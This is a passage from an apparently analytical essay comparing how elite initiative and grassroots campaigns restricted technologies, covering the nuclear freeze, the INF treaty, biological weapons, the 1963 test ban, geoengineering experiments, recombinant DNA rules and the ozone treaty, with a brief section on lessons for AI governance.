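In Congress, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, which gave the movement elite allies in both parties. That August the House of Representatives rejected a version by 204 votes to 202 after heavy White House lobbying. In May 1983 a more Democratic House passed one by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and opponents had added many amendments, including one that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead land-based missile that a freeze would have stopped.

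The Republican-controlled Senate blocked the freeze on 31 October 1983, voting 58 to 40 to set it aside. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. In November 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had promised to pursue one.

Even the successes of 1982 are hard to interpret. Freeze supporters claimed the issue had gained them 20 to 30 seats in the House that November. But unemployment was above 10%, the economy was in its worst recession since the 1930s, and the president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections. Peterson argues that the recession also strengthened the freeze movement, because people resented paying for missiles while Reagan cut social programmes.

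### How the White House responded

Wittner and Maar argue that the campaign worked even though its resolution failed. They begin by arguing that it frightened officials, and the evidence for this is strong. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". David Gergen, the White House communications director, later recalled that many of his colleagues had seen it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". The remark appears in Jeffrey Knopf's 1998 book on protest and American arms control.

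Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to oppose the freeze. He told Wittner that he had ordered each member to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane thought the administration could lose both its new weapons and the 1984 election because of the movement.

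Reagan also began to speak differently. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). The day before, the aide Red Cavaney had advised colleagues not to deride freeze supporters, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the White House would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language".

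These memos leave little doubt that the movement changed Reagan's language. They also show that officials meant the new language to weaken the movement. Some conservatives thought the tactic had backfired. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration".

The effect on negotiations is less clear. On 9 May 1982 Reagan made his first proposal for cutting long-range weapons, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened the next month. He had wanted to complete his build-up first, to negotiate from strength. Santese argues that pressure from the public, Congress and the NATO allies forced him to announce the proposal early. But in the autumn of 1981, before the freeze became a mass movement, the administration had already promised talks. The campaign probably affected the timing of Reagan's offer more than his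 decision to make one.

Congress gave officials a continuing reason to negotiate. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration needed an arms control policy "worthy of the name" to get money for weapons. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in mid-1982, wrote that the political climate kept the United States from matching Soviet missile production. Their testimony is useful because neither man wanted to flatter the protesters.

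### Limits on particular weapons

Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles, far fewer than the administration wanted. Frank Carlucci, a later defence secretary, said that the difficulty of deploying the MX "tended to drive the arms control process". The limit on the MX is the freeze campaign's best claim to have restricted a weapon, but the campaign was not the only cause. Nobody had found a convincing way to protect the missile from a Soviet attack. Some members of Congress voted for both the freeze and the MX, which suggests that they did not expect voters to punish the inconsistency.

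The freeze campaign tried to stop members of Congress from supporting a freeze while voting for the MX missile. In December 1983 its national conference decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Fewer members supported this version because they could not do so and still vote for the MX.

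Congress later took a similar step on anti-satellite weapons. In December 1985, three months after an American fighter plane destroyed a satellite with a missile, Congress barred further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The condition matched the one freeze campaigners had proposed, but arms control specialists had also opposed the tests, so the resemblance alone does not show who persuaded Congress.

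### A proposal from the protesters' banners

The protests in Western Europe were more directly connected to the 1987 treaty. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there from late 1983, in response to the Soviet SS-20, and to offer the Soviet Union talks in the meantime. Huge demonstrations followed. Some of Reagan's advisers rejected European "pressure tactics", but Reagan committed himself to talks in May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Wittner describes this dispute in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

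That November Reagan announced a proposal that became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, according to a White House paper held by the Reagan Library. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

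Burt chuckled as he said it, so the remark is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The evidence about motives is much stronger. Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. Richard Perle of the Pentagon, who designed the proposal, had little interest in an agreement. He recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had hesitated only because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency called the proposal "a formula for stalemate".

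Officials adopted the protesters' demand because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, and at first it did. By March 1983 European governments were desperate for progress, and Reagan offered an interim deal with equal numbers of missiles on both sides, but the Soviet Union did not accept that either.

The original offer nevertheless limited what the administration could do later. When Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to remove the missiles, Shultz judged that backing out would be "political dynamite". Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, admitted that she too had supported the zero option hoping that Moscow would never accept it. A government that adopts a popular demand without meaning it may still have to honour it if the other side agrees.

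The American freeze campaign deserves little credit for this proposal. Santese found that until the end of 1981 the White House worried more about the European protests than about those at home.

### The case against the movement

Peterson and several of Reagan's biographers doubt that the freeze campaign changed his policy. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and in 1945, as a film actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them. They think his later proposals came from his own convictions, and that he expanded the arsenal because he thought the buildup would force the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts.

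Maar replies that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to officials who detested arms control. Shultz reported a remark that suggests both accounts are partly right. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told him that if things got "hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Reagan himself wanted abolition, but he named public pressure as a reason to act on that wish.

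Peterson also describes how the White House fought the campaign. Aides proposed using abortion to divide its Catholic supporters, whose bishops opposed both abortion and the arms race. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement, though an FBI report found that the Soviet Union did not control it. These attacks did little to change opinion. In 1983 evangelical Christians, whom Reagan's aides had expected to be allies, still favoured a freeze by about three to one.

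Missile defence was a more effective answer to the freeze movement. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began to debate the freeze, Reagan announced research on a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July, recommending the technology partly as a reply to the freeze. The shield gave Reagan his own proposal for ending the threat of nuclear war, and activists struggled to rally people against what was only a research project. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards polled people on missile defence.

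Missile defence hurt the movement. Peterson calls missile defence partly a response to the freeze, which weakens Peterson's own claim that Reagan saw the freeze as a domestic problem and not one that affected his foreign policy. If it was such a response, the movement did influence weapons policy, but in a direction it opposed. The dispute over missile defence then helped to delay the missile treaty.

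By the end of 1983 the campaign was weakening. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow harder to defend. NATO began deploying its missiles that autumn, despite the European protests. American news coverage of the freeze soon fell sharply, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group. Peterson concludes that the freeze campaign had no influence on policy in Reagan's second term.

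Other critics argue that the movement would have prevented the 1987 treaty if it had succeeded. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that a freeze "removes any leverage we might have" to achieve real reductions, in a passage quoted by Partisan Review (1986). Reason's *The Left* called the peace movement's claim to credit for the treaty "utterly false", on the ground that its advice would have produced a worse treaty or none. The objection has force because a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet Union with about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could strike American allies, and the United States with no comparable missiles to trade for them.

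### How the 1987 treaty came about

The Soviet Union made most of the major concessions, so an explanation of the treaty has to account for decisions in Moscow. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev still refused to reach a deal on the European missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. He later agreed to scrap the Oka, a newly deployed missile, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe the Oka as one of the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

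The American missiles were one reason for these concessions. In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), Gorbachev said Soviet leaders had concluded that deploying their own missiles was a mistake, because it had allowed the United States to place Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow. He compared this to "holding a gun to our head". His account supports the critics, at least on the Pershing IIs, but it does not show that Reagan's wider build-up forced the Soviet Union to give way, which Gorbachev and his advisers denied.

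Wittner emphasises Gorbachev's contacts with Western campaigners. The best evidence that public opinion affected the treaty is Gorbachev's remark to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, in February 1987 that negotiating on the missiles separately would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He had no campaigners to please at that meeting. In 1988 he also told The Washington Post that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations, but this is weaker evidence because he may have been complimenting an audience whose support he wanted.

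Gorbachev had other reasons besides public opinion. The record of the same discussion, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, begins with his complaint that the Geneva arms talks were reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, then suggested separating the SS-20s, though he called it a step backwards. Some of the campaigners who reached Gorbachev were doctors and scientists, and their influence may have come as much from their expertise as from the mass protests.

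The 1987 INF Treaty contained a demand from the European protests, and without them Washington might never have proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles. But the Pershing IIs, which the same protesters had tried to keep out, gave Moscow more reason to accept the proposal.

### Did the campaign secure its objectives?

Wittner writes that by the early 1990s the freeze campaign "had succeeded in securing its objectives". The table compares the three parts of Forsberg's demand with events up to the treaty.

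| Demand | What happened by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing | The Soviet Union stopped for about eighteen months from August 1985, but the United States kept testing |
| Stop production | Both countries went on building nuclear weapons |
| Stop deployment | NATO's new missiles arrived from 1983 and the first MX missiles in 1986; the treaty then required the destruction of one class of missiles |

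*Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) reports that the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1985, when it reached about 63,000. Wittner's claim depends on what happened after the Cold War, including the halt in American testing in 1992. By then the freeze campaign had been part of another organisation for five years. The Soviet Union had also dissolved, which is a more obvious cause than the campaign.

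The 1987 treaty was not a freeze either. A freeze would have kept arsenals as they were. The treaty was the first to require the destruction of existing weapons, according to the State Department's *Milestones*. At the signing, Reagan said that, unlike earlier agreements, it "didn't simply codify the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recall in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*.

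The evidence is strongest that the American freeze campaign changed rhetoric, because White House memos link the two directly. There is also evidence that it led to earlier proposals and more flexible positions in negotiations, though European protesters, allied governments and Congress contributed too. The evidence that it directly affected weapons is weakest, and consists mainly of the limit on the MX and perhaps the ban on anti-satellite tests. Harrison's rough estimates show a similar pattern, with the campaign influencing Reagan's turn towards arms control more than it influenced the treaties.

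The difference in what Reagan had to give up probably explains much of this pattern. He could change his language in a single broadcast without giving up anything. A halt to the arms race would have meant giving up the weapons programme he had campaigned on, and it also needed the agreement of a Soviet government that American voters could not remove.

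## Three further cases that separate experts from protesters

In all four main cases, experts, campaigners and people with money or power at stake acted at about the same time, so it is hard to say what any of them could have achieved alone. Their effects are easier to separate in three other cases. Officials and scientists banned biological weapons, although few people had campaigned against those weapons in particular. Scientists and a mass movement both pressed for the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Small campaign groups helped to stop two university experiments in solar geoengineering, although no law prohibited the experiments.

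### Biological weapons: a ban made by officials

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which dated from the Second World War. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The army kept its chemical stockpile, but Nixon promised that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. He also asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits their first use in war.

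The decision came out of a review that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had ordered that May at the request of the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to attack with germs, but most other officials saw little use for it. Germs take days to act, and the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

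According to the Issues in Science and Technology article *Biological warfare*, it is plausible that defence planners also wanted these weapons gone everywhere because they feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile poorer countries. Nixon could suggest that germ weapons were useless by giving them up, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale.

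Scientists helped make this case. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had advised the government's arms control agency and knew Kissinger personally. His influence is clearest on toxins, the poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes copy. Nixon's November statement left their status open, and he renounced them only in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Meselson alone. The claim comes from the introduction to an interview with him, so it calls for some caution. But there were no marches against toxins, and expert advice is the most likely explanation.

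Public anger was mainly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve agent nearby. In July 1969 a leak on Okinawa revealed that the United States stored nerve agent there. American forces in Vietnam were also using tear gas and herbicides, which drew protests at home and abroad.

The historian Susan Wright sees Nixon's change of policy as a general response to this criticism, though she calls his precise reasons obscure. She suggests that he compromised by giving up the weapons with the least military value and keeping the herbicides and tear gas. That reading fits the outcome well. The protests probably helped put the subject on the agenda and made a concession attractive, but officials chose what to concede, and they kept the herbicides that the protesters most wanted to eliminate.

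Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on covering chemical weapons too, but dropped this condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but has no system of inspection. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

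The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and in 1994 a team led by Meselson published evidence that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant.

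Officials and their advisers were therefore enough to end the American programme, when few of them valued it. They could not stop the Soviet programme, because the treaty gave foreigners no right to inspect it and Soviet citizens could not freely protest.

### The 1963 test ban: a movement against fallout

The campaign against nuclear testing began after the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

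Scientists then explained why people far from the test sites should worry. Explosions in the atmosphere release strontium-90, a radioactive substance chemically similar to calcium. It falls with the rain onto grass, cows pass it into their milk, and children's bodies build it into their bones and teeth. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

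That December, scientists and citizens in St Louis began the Baby Tooth Survey. Parents posted their children's milk teeth to the organisers, who sorted them by the child's year of birth so that laboratories could measure the strontium-90 in them. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, confirmed that teeth could show how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. The survey eventually collected roughly 300,000 teeth, producing scientific evidence and involving a great many families in the issue.

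Mass campaigns grew alongside this research. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 and ran newspaper advertisements against nuclear testing. On 1 November 1961, women in about sixty American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate, and formed Women Strike for Peace.

By then governments had already tried a pause without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Public opposition had helped bring about the pause but could not keep governments from resuming tests, least of all the Soviet government.

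After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted an agreement that would reduce the danger. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks that July. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of SANE, had carried messages between the two leaders, so the campaign also had a direct route to them.

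The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect from a distance, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. Khrushchev, who regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three. Leaving out underground tests made these inspections unnecessary.

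The exemption also won over opponents at home. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States ran a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers conducted more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Wiesner had worked for a ban from inside the White House, so his account goes against his own interest. But the campaign does not explain the treaty's timing. The United States and Britain formally offered a ban that exempted underground tests in August 1962, and Khrushchev turned it down. He accepted it only after the missile crisis, when he was also quarrelling with China.

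Public pressure probably explains the content of the ban better than its date. Most people feared fallout, and moving tests underground removed most of it without slowing the arms race. Once the treaty had dealt with the fallout in children's milk, the movement shrank, and the groups that wanted to end all testing lost much of their support.

### Two university experiments in solar geoengineering

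Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to release fine particles into the stratosphere. Sulphate particles would probably work, but they would damage the ozone layer and heat the stratosphere, with uncertain effects on the weather. Many opponents also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem they call moral hazard.

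SPICE, a government-funded British project, planned one of the first outdoor tests. According to SRM360's *SPICE*, an entry in a public register of such experiments, researchers would have hung a kilometre-long hose from a balloon and pumped water up it. They wanted to learn how a tethered balloon behaves, because a longer hose might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere. The project was announced on 14 September 2011, according to the University of Bristol's *SPICE project announced at British Science Festival* (2011).

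The test was in trouble within two weeks. On 26 September the ETC Group, a small campaign organisation, published an open letter against it that more than 50 groups eventually signed. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, the decision to postpone the test came earlier that day, so the letter cannot have caused it, although the expectation of such opposition was part of the reason. News of the delay came three days later. In *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, explained that a review panel had recommended more consultation and that the SPICE scientists agreed. He added that he was not dismayed and looked forward to talking to people with strong opinions.

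The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson told *Nature* that it was "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment", but that going ahead without agreed rules would be "somewhat premature", according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012). Two people involved in SPICE had applied to patent the delivery system before the project started, and Watson also objected to that application. The rest of the team learned of it about a year into the work. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project* lists public engagement as a third concern. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 10 to 30 percentage points. The lower end seems more likely, since the patent dispute alone gave the scientists a strong reason to stop.

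Harvard's SCoPEx would have gone further and released particles. The Keutsch Group, which ran the project, planned to send a balloon carrying instruments to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably chalk dust. Propellers would have mixed the material into a column of air about a kilometre long, and the balloon would then have flown back through that air to measure the effects. The team expected no significant hazard to people or the environment. If it had used sulphate, it would have released less than an airliner does in a minute.

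The researchers planned only a trial of the balloon and its equipment for June 2021, near Kiruna in northern Sweden, with no particles on board. Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, and the team promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

The Saami are an Indigenous people whose homeland includes that area. The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups rejected the flight in a letter dated 24 February 2021, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation*. They saw "no acceptable reasons" for carrying out the project in Sweden or anywhere else. They sent copies to the Swedish government and to the state-owned company that would launch the balloon.

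In late March the company announced that it and Harvard had called off the 2021 flight, according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*. The advisory committee had recommended waiting until it could consult the Swedish public. The Keutsch Group's response supports the view that the letter mattered, because the group accepted a delay for consultation "broadly inclusive of indigenous populations", which directly answered the people who had just objected.

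According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) put this in "late 2023". On 18 March 2024 the lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment.

Frumkin and Peng report in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that David Keith, who started the project with Keutsch, said activists and critical press coverage had made it harder to go ahead. But Keith had also left Harvard for Chicago in 2023. Harrison's estimate that protest added 30 to 60 points is convincing for the cancelled 2021 flight but less certain for the final decision three years later.

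Neither campaign needed a mass movement. Both experiments offered little immediate benefit to anyone with power, and each had a review panel that could delay it, so a few organisations could win by persuading a handful of people. The panels had asked for consultation and had not judged the tests unsafe.

### What firms and governments have done since

The cancellations stopped the most transparent experiments but not all activity. In September 2022 an independent researcher, Andrew Lockley, released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon launched in southern England, according to SRM360's *SATAN*. That year the American company Make Sunsets began launching balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur, and sold "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, but the company continued in the United States. It had enough cash left for thirteen months, according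 to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, December 2026).

A larger company, Stardust, is developing its own particles and wants to sell governments a complete system for spreading and monitoring them. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The company is also seeking patents, the issue that helped end SPICE. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that a 2023 investor document mentioned outdoor experiments that the public had not heard about. Stardust says that these were equipment checks with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, and that it has no current plans for outdoor tests.

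Britain has returned to the field more cautiously. A government research agency, ARIA, is funding a balloon experiment scheduled for 2026 to 2028 in Britain, the United States or both. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* explains that the balloon will carry mineral dust in a box, expose it to the stratosphere for up to a few weeks and bring it back. None of the dust will be released, which suggests that objections to earlier projects still influence what public funders support.

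Opinion on geoengineering is shifting among experts and officials. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss it, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of such research. In September two former government insiders said that American and European policymakers were considering the technology but not yet willing to say so publicly (Hiar, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) warns that states and companies increasingly seek a strategic advantage while rules lag behind.

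A different kind of opposition has grown in the United States. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, with support from people who believe that aircraft already spray the public with secret chemicals. Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that a campaign called The GeoFight is using lawsuits, donations and social media against sunlight-reflecting technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) opposes such bans. Its later article, *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), welcomes signs that Alaska is moving from a ban towards permits. The state bans are stronger evidence than SPICE or SCoPEx that public pressure can produce a restriction without expert support, although legislators still had to pass them.

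### Whether either force was enough

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began the restriction | Officials, with advice from scientists | Scientists and mass campaigns, then heads of government | Small campaign groups and review panels |
| Who opposed it | The Joint Chiefs; Soviet leaders in secret | Weapons scientists and some generals and senators | Some of the researchers |
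| What it restricted | Development, production and stockpiling | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Two university experiments |
| What escaped | The secret Soviet programme | Underground tests; French and Chinese tests | Small private releases; company research |

Elite initiative was nearly enough to restrict biological weapons, in a country whose leaders had a better weapon and wanted to keep biological ones from others. Grassroots pressure never worked without someone in authority to act on it. In 1963 that was two heads of government who had just frightened each other, and in 2021 it was a committee that Harvard had promised to obey. In each case, whatever escaped restriction was either controlled by people the successful side could not reach or something that those in power were unwilling to give up.

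### AI Impacts on resisted temptations

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined three technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all despite large benefits: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from these cases in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and flagged some of the lessons as very speculative.

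Korzekwa's main conclusion is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that violated medical ethics by infecting volunteers would risk being fined, damaging its reputation, and perhaps going out of business. Regulators reinforce this caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

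Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is young. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for ozone research, published an article that took geoengineering with particles seriously. Within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. So Korzekwa goes too far in writing that scientists and activists have "effectively prevented" research, because they prevented some outdoor experiments while theoretical work and computer modeling flourished.

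Limits on use can also slow a technology's development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Costs rose much less steeply in France than in the United States, which suggests that national rules made a large difference. Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also block the experiments that might show it.

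Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about how strong the temptation was. Geoengineering, by Korzekwa's estimate, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but no single company or country could collect most of that benefit. AI Impacts also chose technologies that people had held back from, so its studies cannot show how often similar norms fail.

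Korzekwa expected norms to constrain AI to some degree, but thought a taboo might not work in AI because many people have already built careers in the field. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine than to recognise a nuclear plant under construction.

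## Why some restrictions lasted and others lapsed

Of the restrictions in the four main cases, the ozone treaty has lasted best. Governments have tightened it repeatedly since 1987, and every country has joined. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA are still in force, but they now place few requirements on most experiments. The European Union began approving GM products again in 2004, yet its farmers grow only one GM crop. The 1987 missile treaty was in force for 31 years and then collapsed.

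Judging these outcomes requires considering whether the danger remained when a restriction was relaxed or ended, as well as how long it lasted. The public lost little protection when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed its guidelines, because most of the experiments had turned out to be safe. The missile treaty, however, ended while the missiles it had banned were still as dangerous as before.

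### Recombinant DNA: rules that followed the evidence

NIH based its 1976 guidelines on guesses about risk, which biologists soon began to test. In June 1977 about fifty specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, could cause an epidemic. They concluded that it almost certainly could not. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and no longer survived well in the human gut, even with a few added genes.

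Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then carried out the kind of experiment critics feared most in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other biologists had found in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident.

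In December 1978 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued looser guidelines. He exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for most others. He also required that a fifth of each institution's safety committee come from outside it, so the public gained seats. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 appeal, and another biologist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded, but within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

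Companies and researchers had reasons besides the evidence to want the restrictions relaxed. By 1978 companies were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and American researchers complained that they were losing ground to Europe. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the expert meetings defined the danger too narrowly, by asking whether E. coli K-12 could start an epidemic and paying less attention to risks to laboratory workers and from other microbes. Her criticism fairly describes how scientists reached agreement, but the decision to relax the restrictions has held up well, since nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that biologists deferred in 1974.

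The remaining rules are strictest where the original worry still makes sense. Under the 2024 version of the guidelines, a researcher needs the NIH director's approval to give a microbe resistance to a drug if it does not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control. Work with genes for extremely potent toxins also needs NIH approval. The Berg committee had named both kinds of experiment in its 1974 appeal. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its NIH funding.

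Cambridge, Massachusetts, still requires laboratories to get a city permit for recombinant DNA work, although it brought its ordinance into line with the looser federal guidelines. Public pressure led to permanent local oversight, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) continued to determine how strict the rules were.

Campaigners had less lasting success against the release of engineered organisms outdoors. NIH approved the first such experiment in 1983, a test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Researchers did the assessments and released the bacteria in California in 1987. The lawsuit had succeeded because the environmental review was inadequate, so the delay ended once the review was complete.

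### The ozone treaty: a rule that members can tighten quickly

Members of the Montreal Protocol can change the limits on a chemical it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice. It binds every member, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

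Governments have used the quick procedure six times and amended the treaty five times. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to 1996.

The procedure makes a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, even though the same majority that tightens a limit could in principle relax it. The difference comes partly from expert panels, which must review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. It also comes from companies that have invested in substitutes and would lose money if the old chemicals returned.

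But companies could not rely on keeping the substitutes either. Many had replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though less of it. In 2007 the Federated States of Micronesia led a campaign to phase out HCFCs sooner, with support from Argentina, Brazil, the EU and the United States, and won agreement within six months. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments are now reducing HFCs too under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which 172 countries had ratified by January 2026.

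Two other parts of the treaty brought in countries that had little reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, so a country that stayed outside lost both customers and suppliers. The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990, pays developing countries' extra costs of replacing the chemicals. China and India, which had both held out for financial help, joined in 1991 and 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars.

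The treaty faced its most serious case of cheating after the CFC phase-out was supposed to be complete. In May 2018 American government scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

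The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted producers. By 2019 global emissions had nearly returned to their earlier level. The ozone layer suffered little damage because the episode was fairly short.

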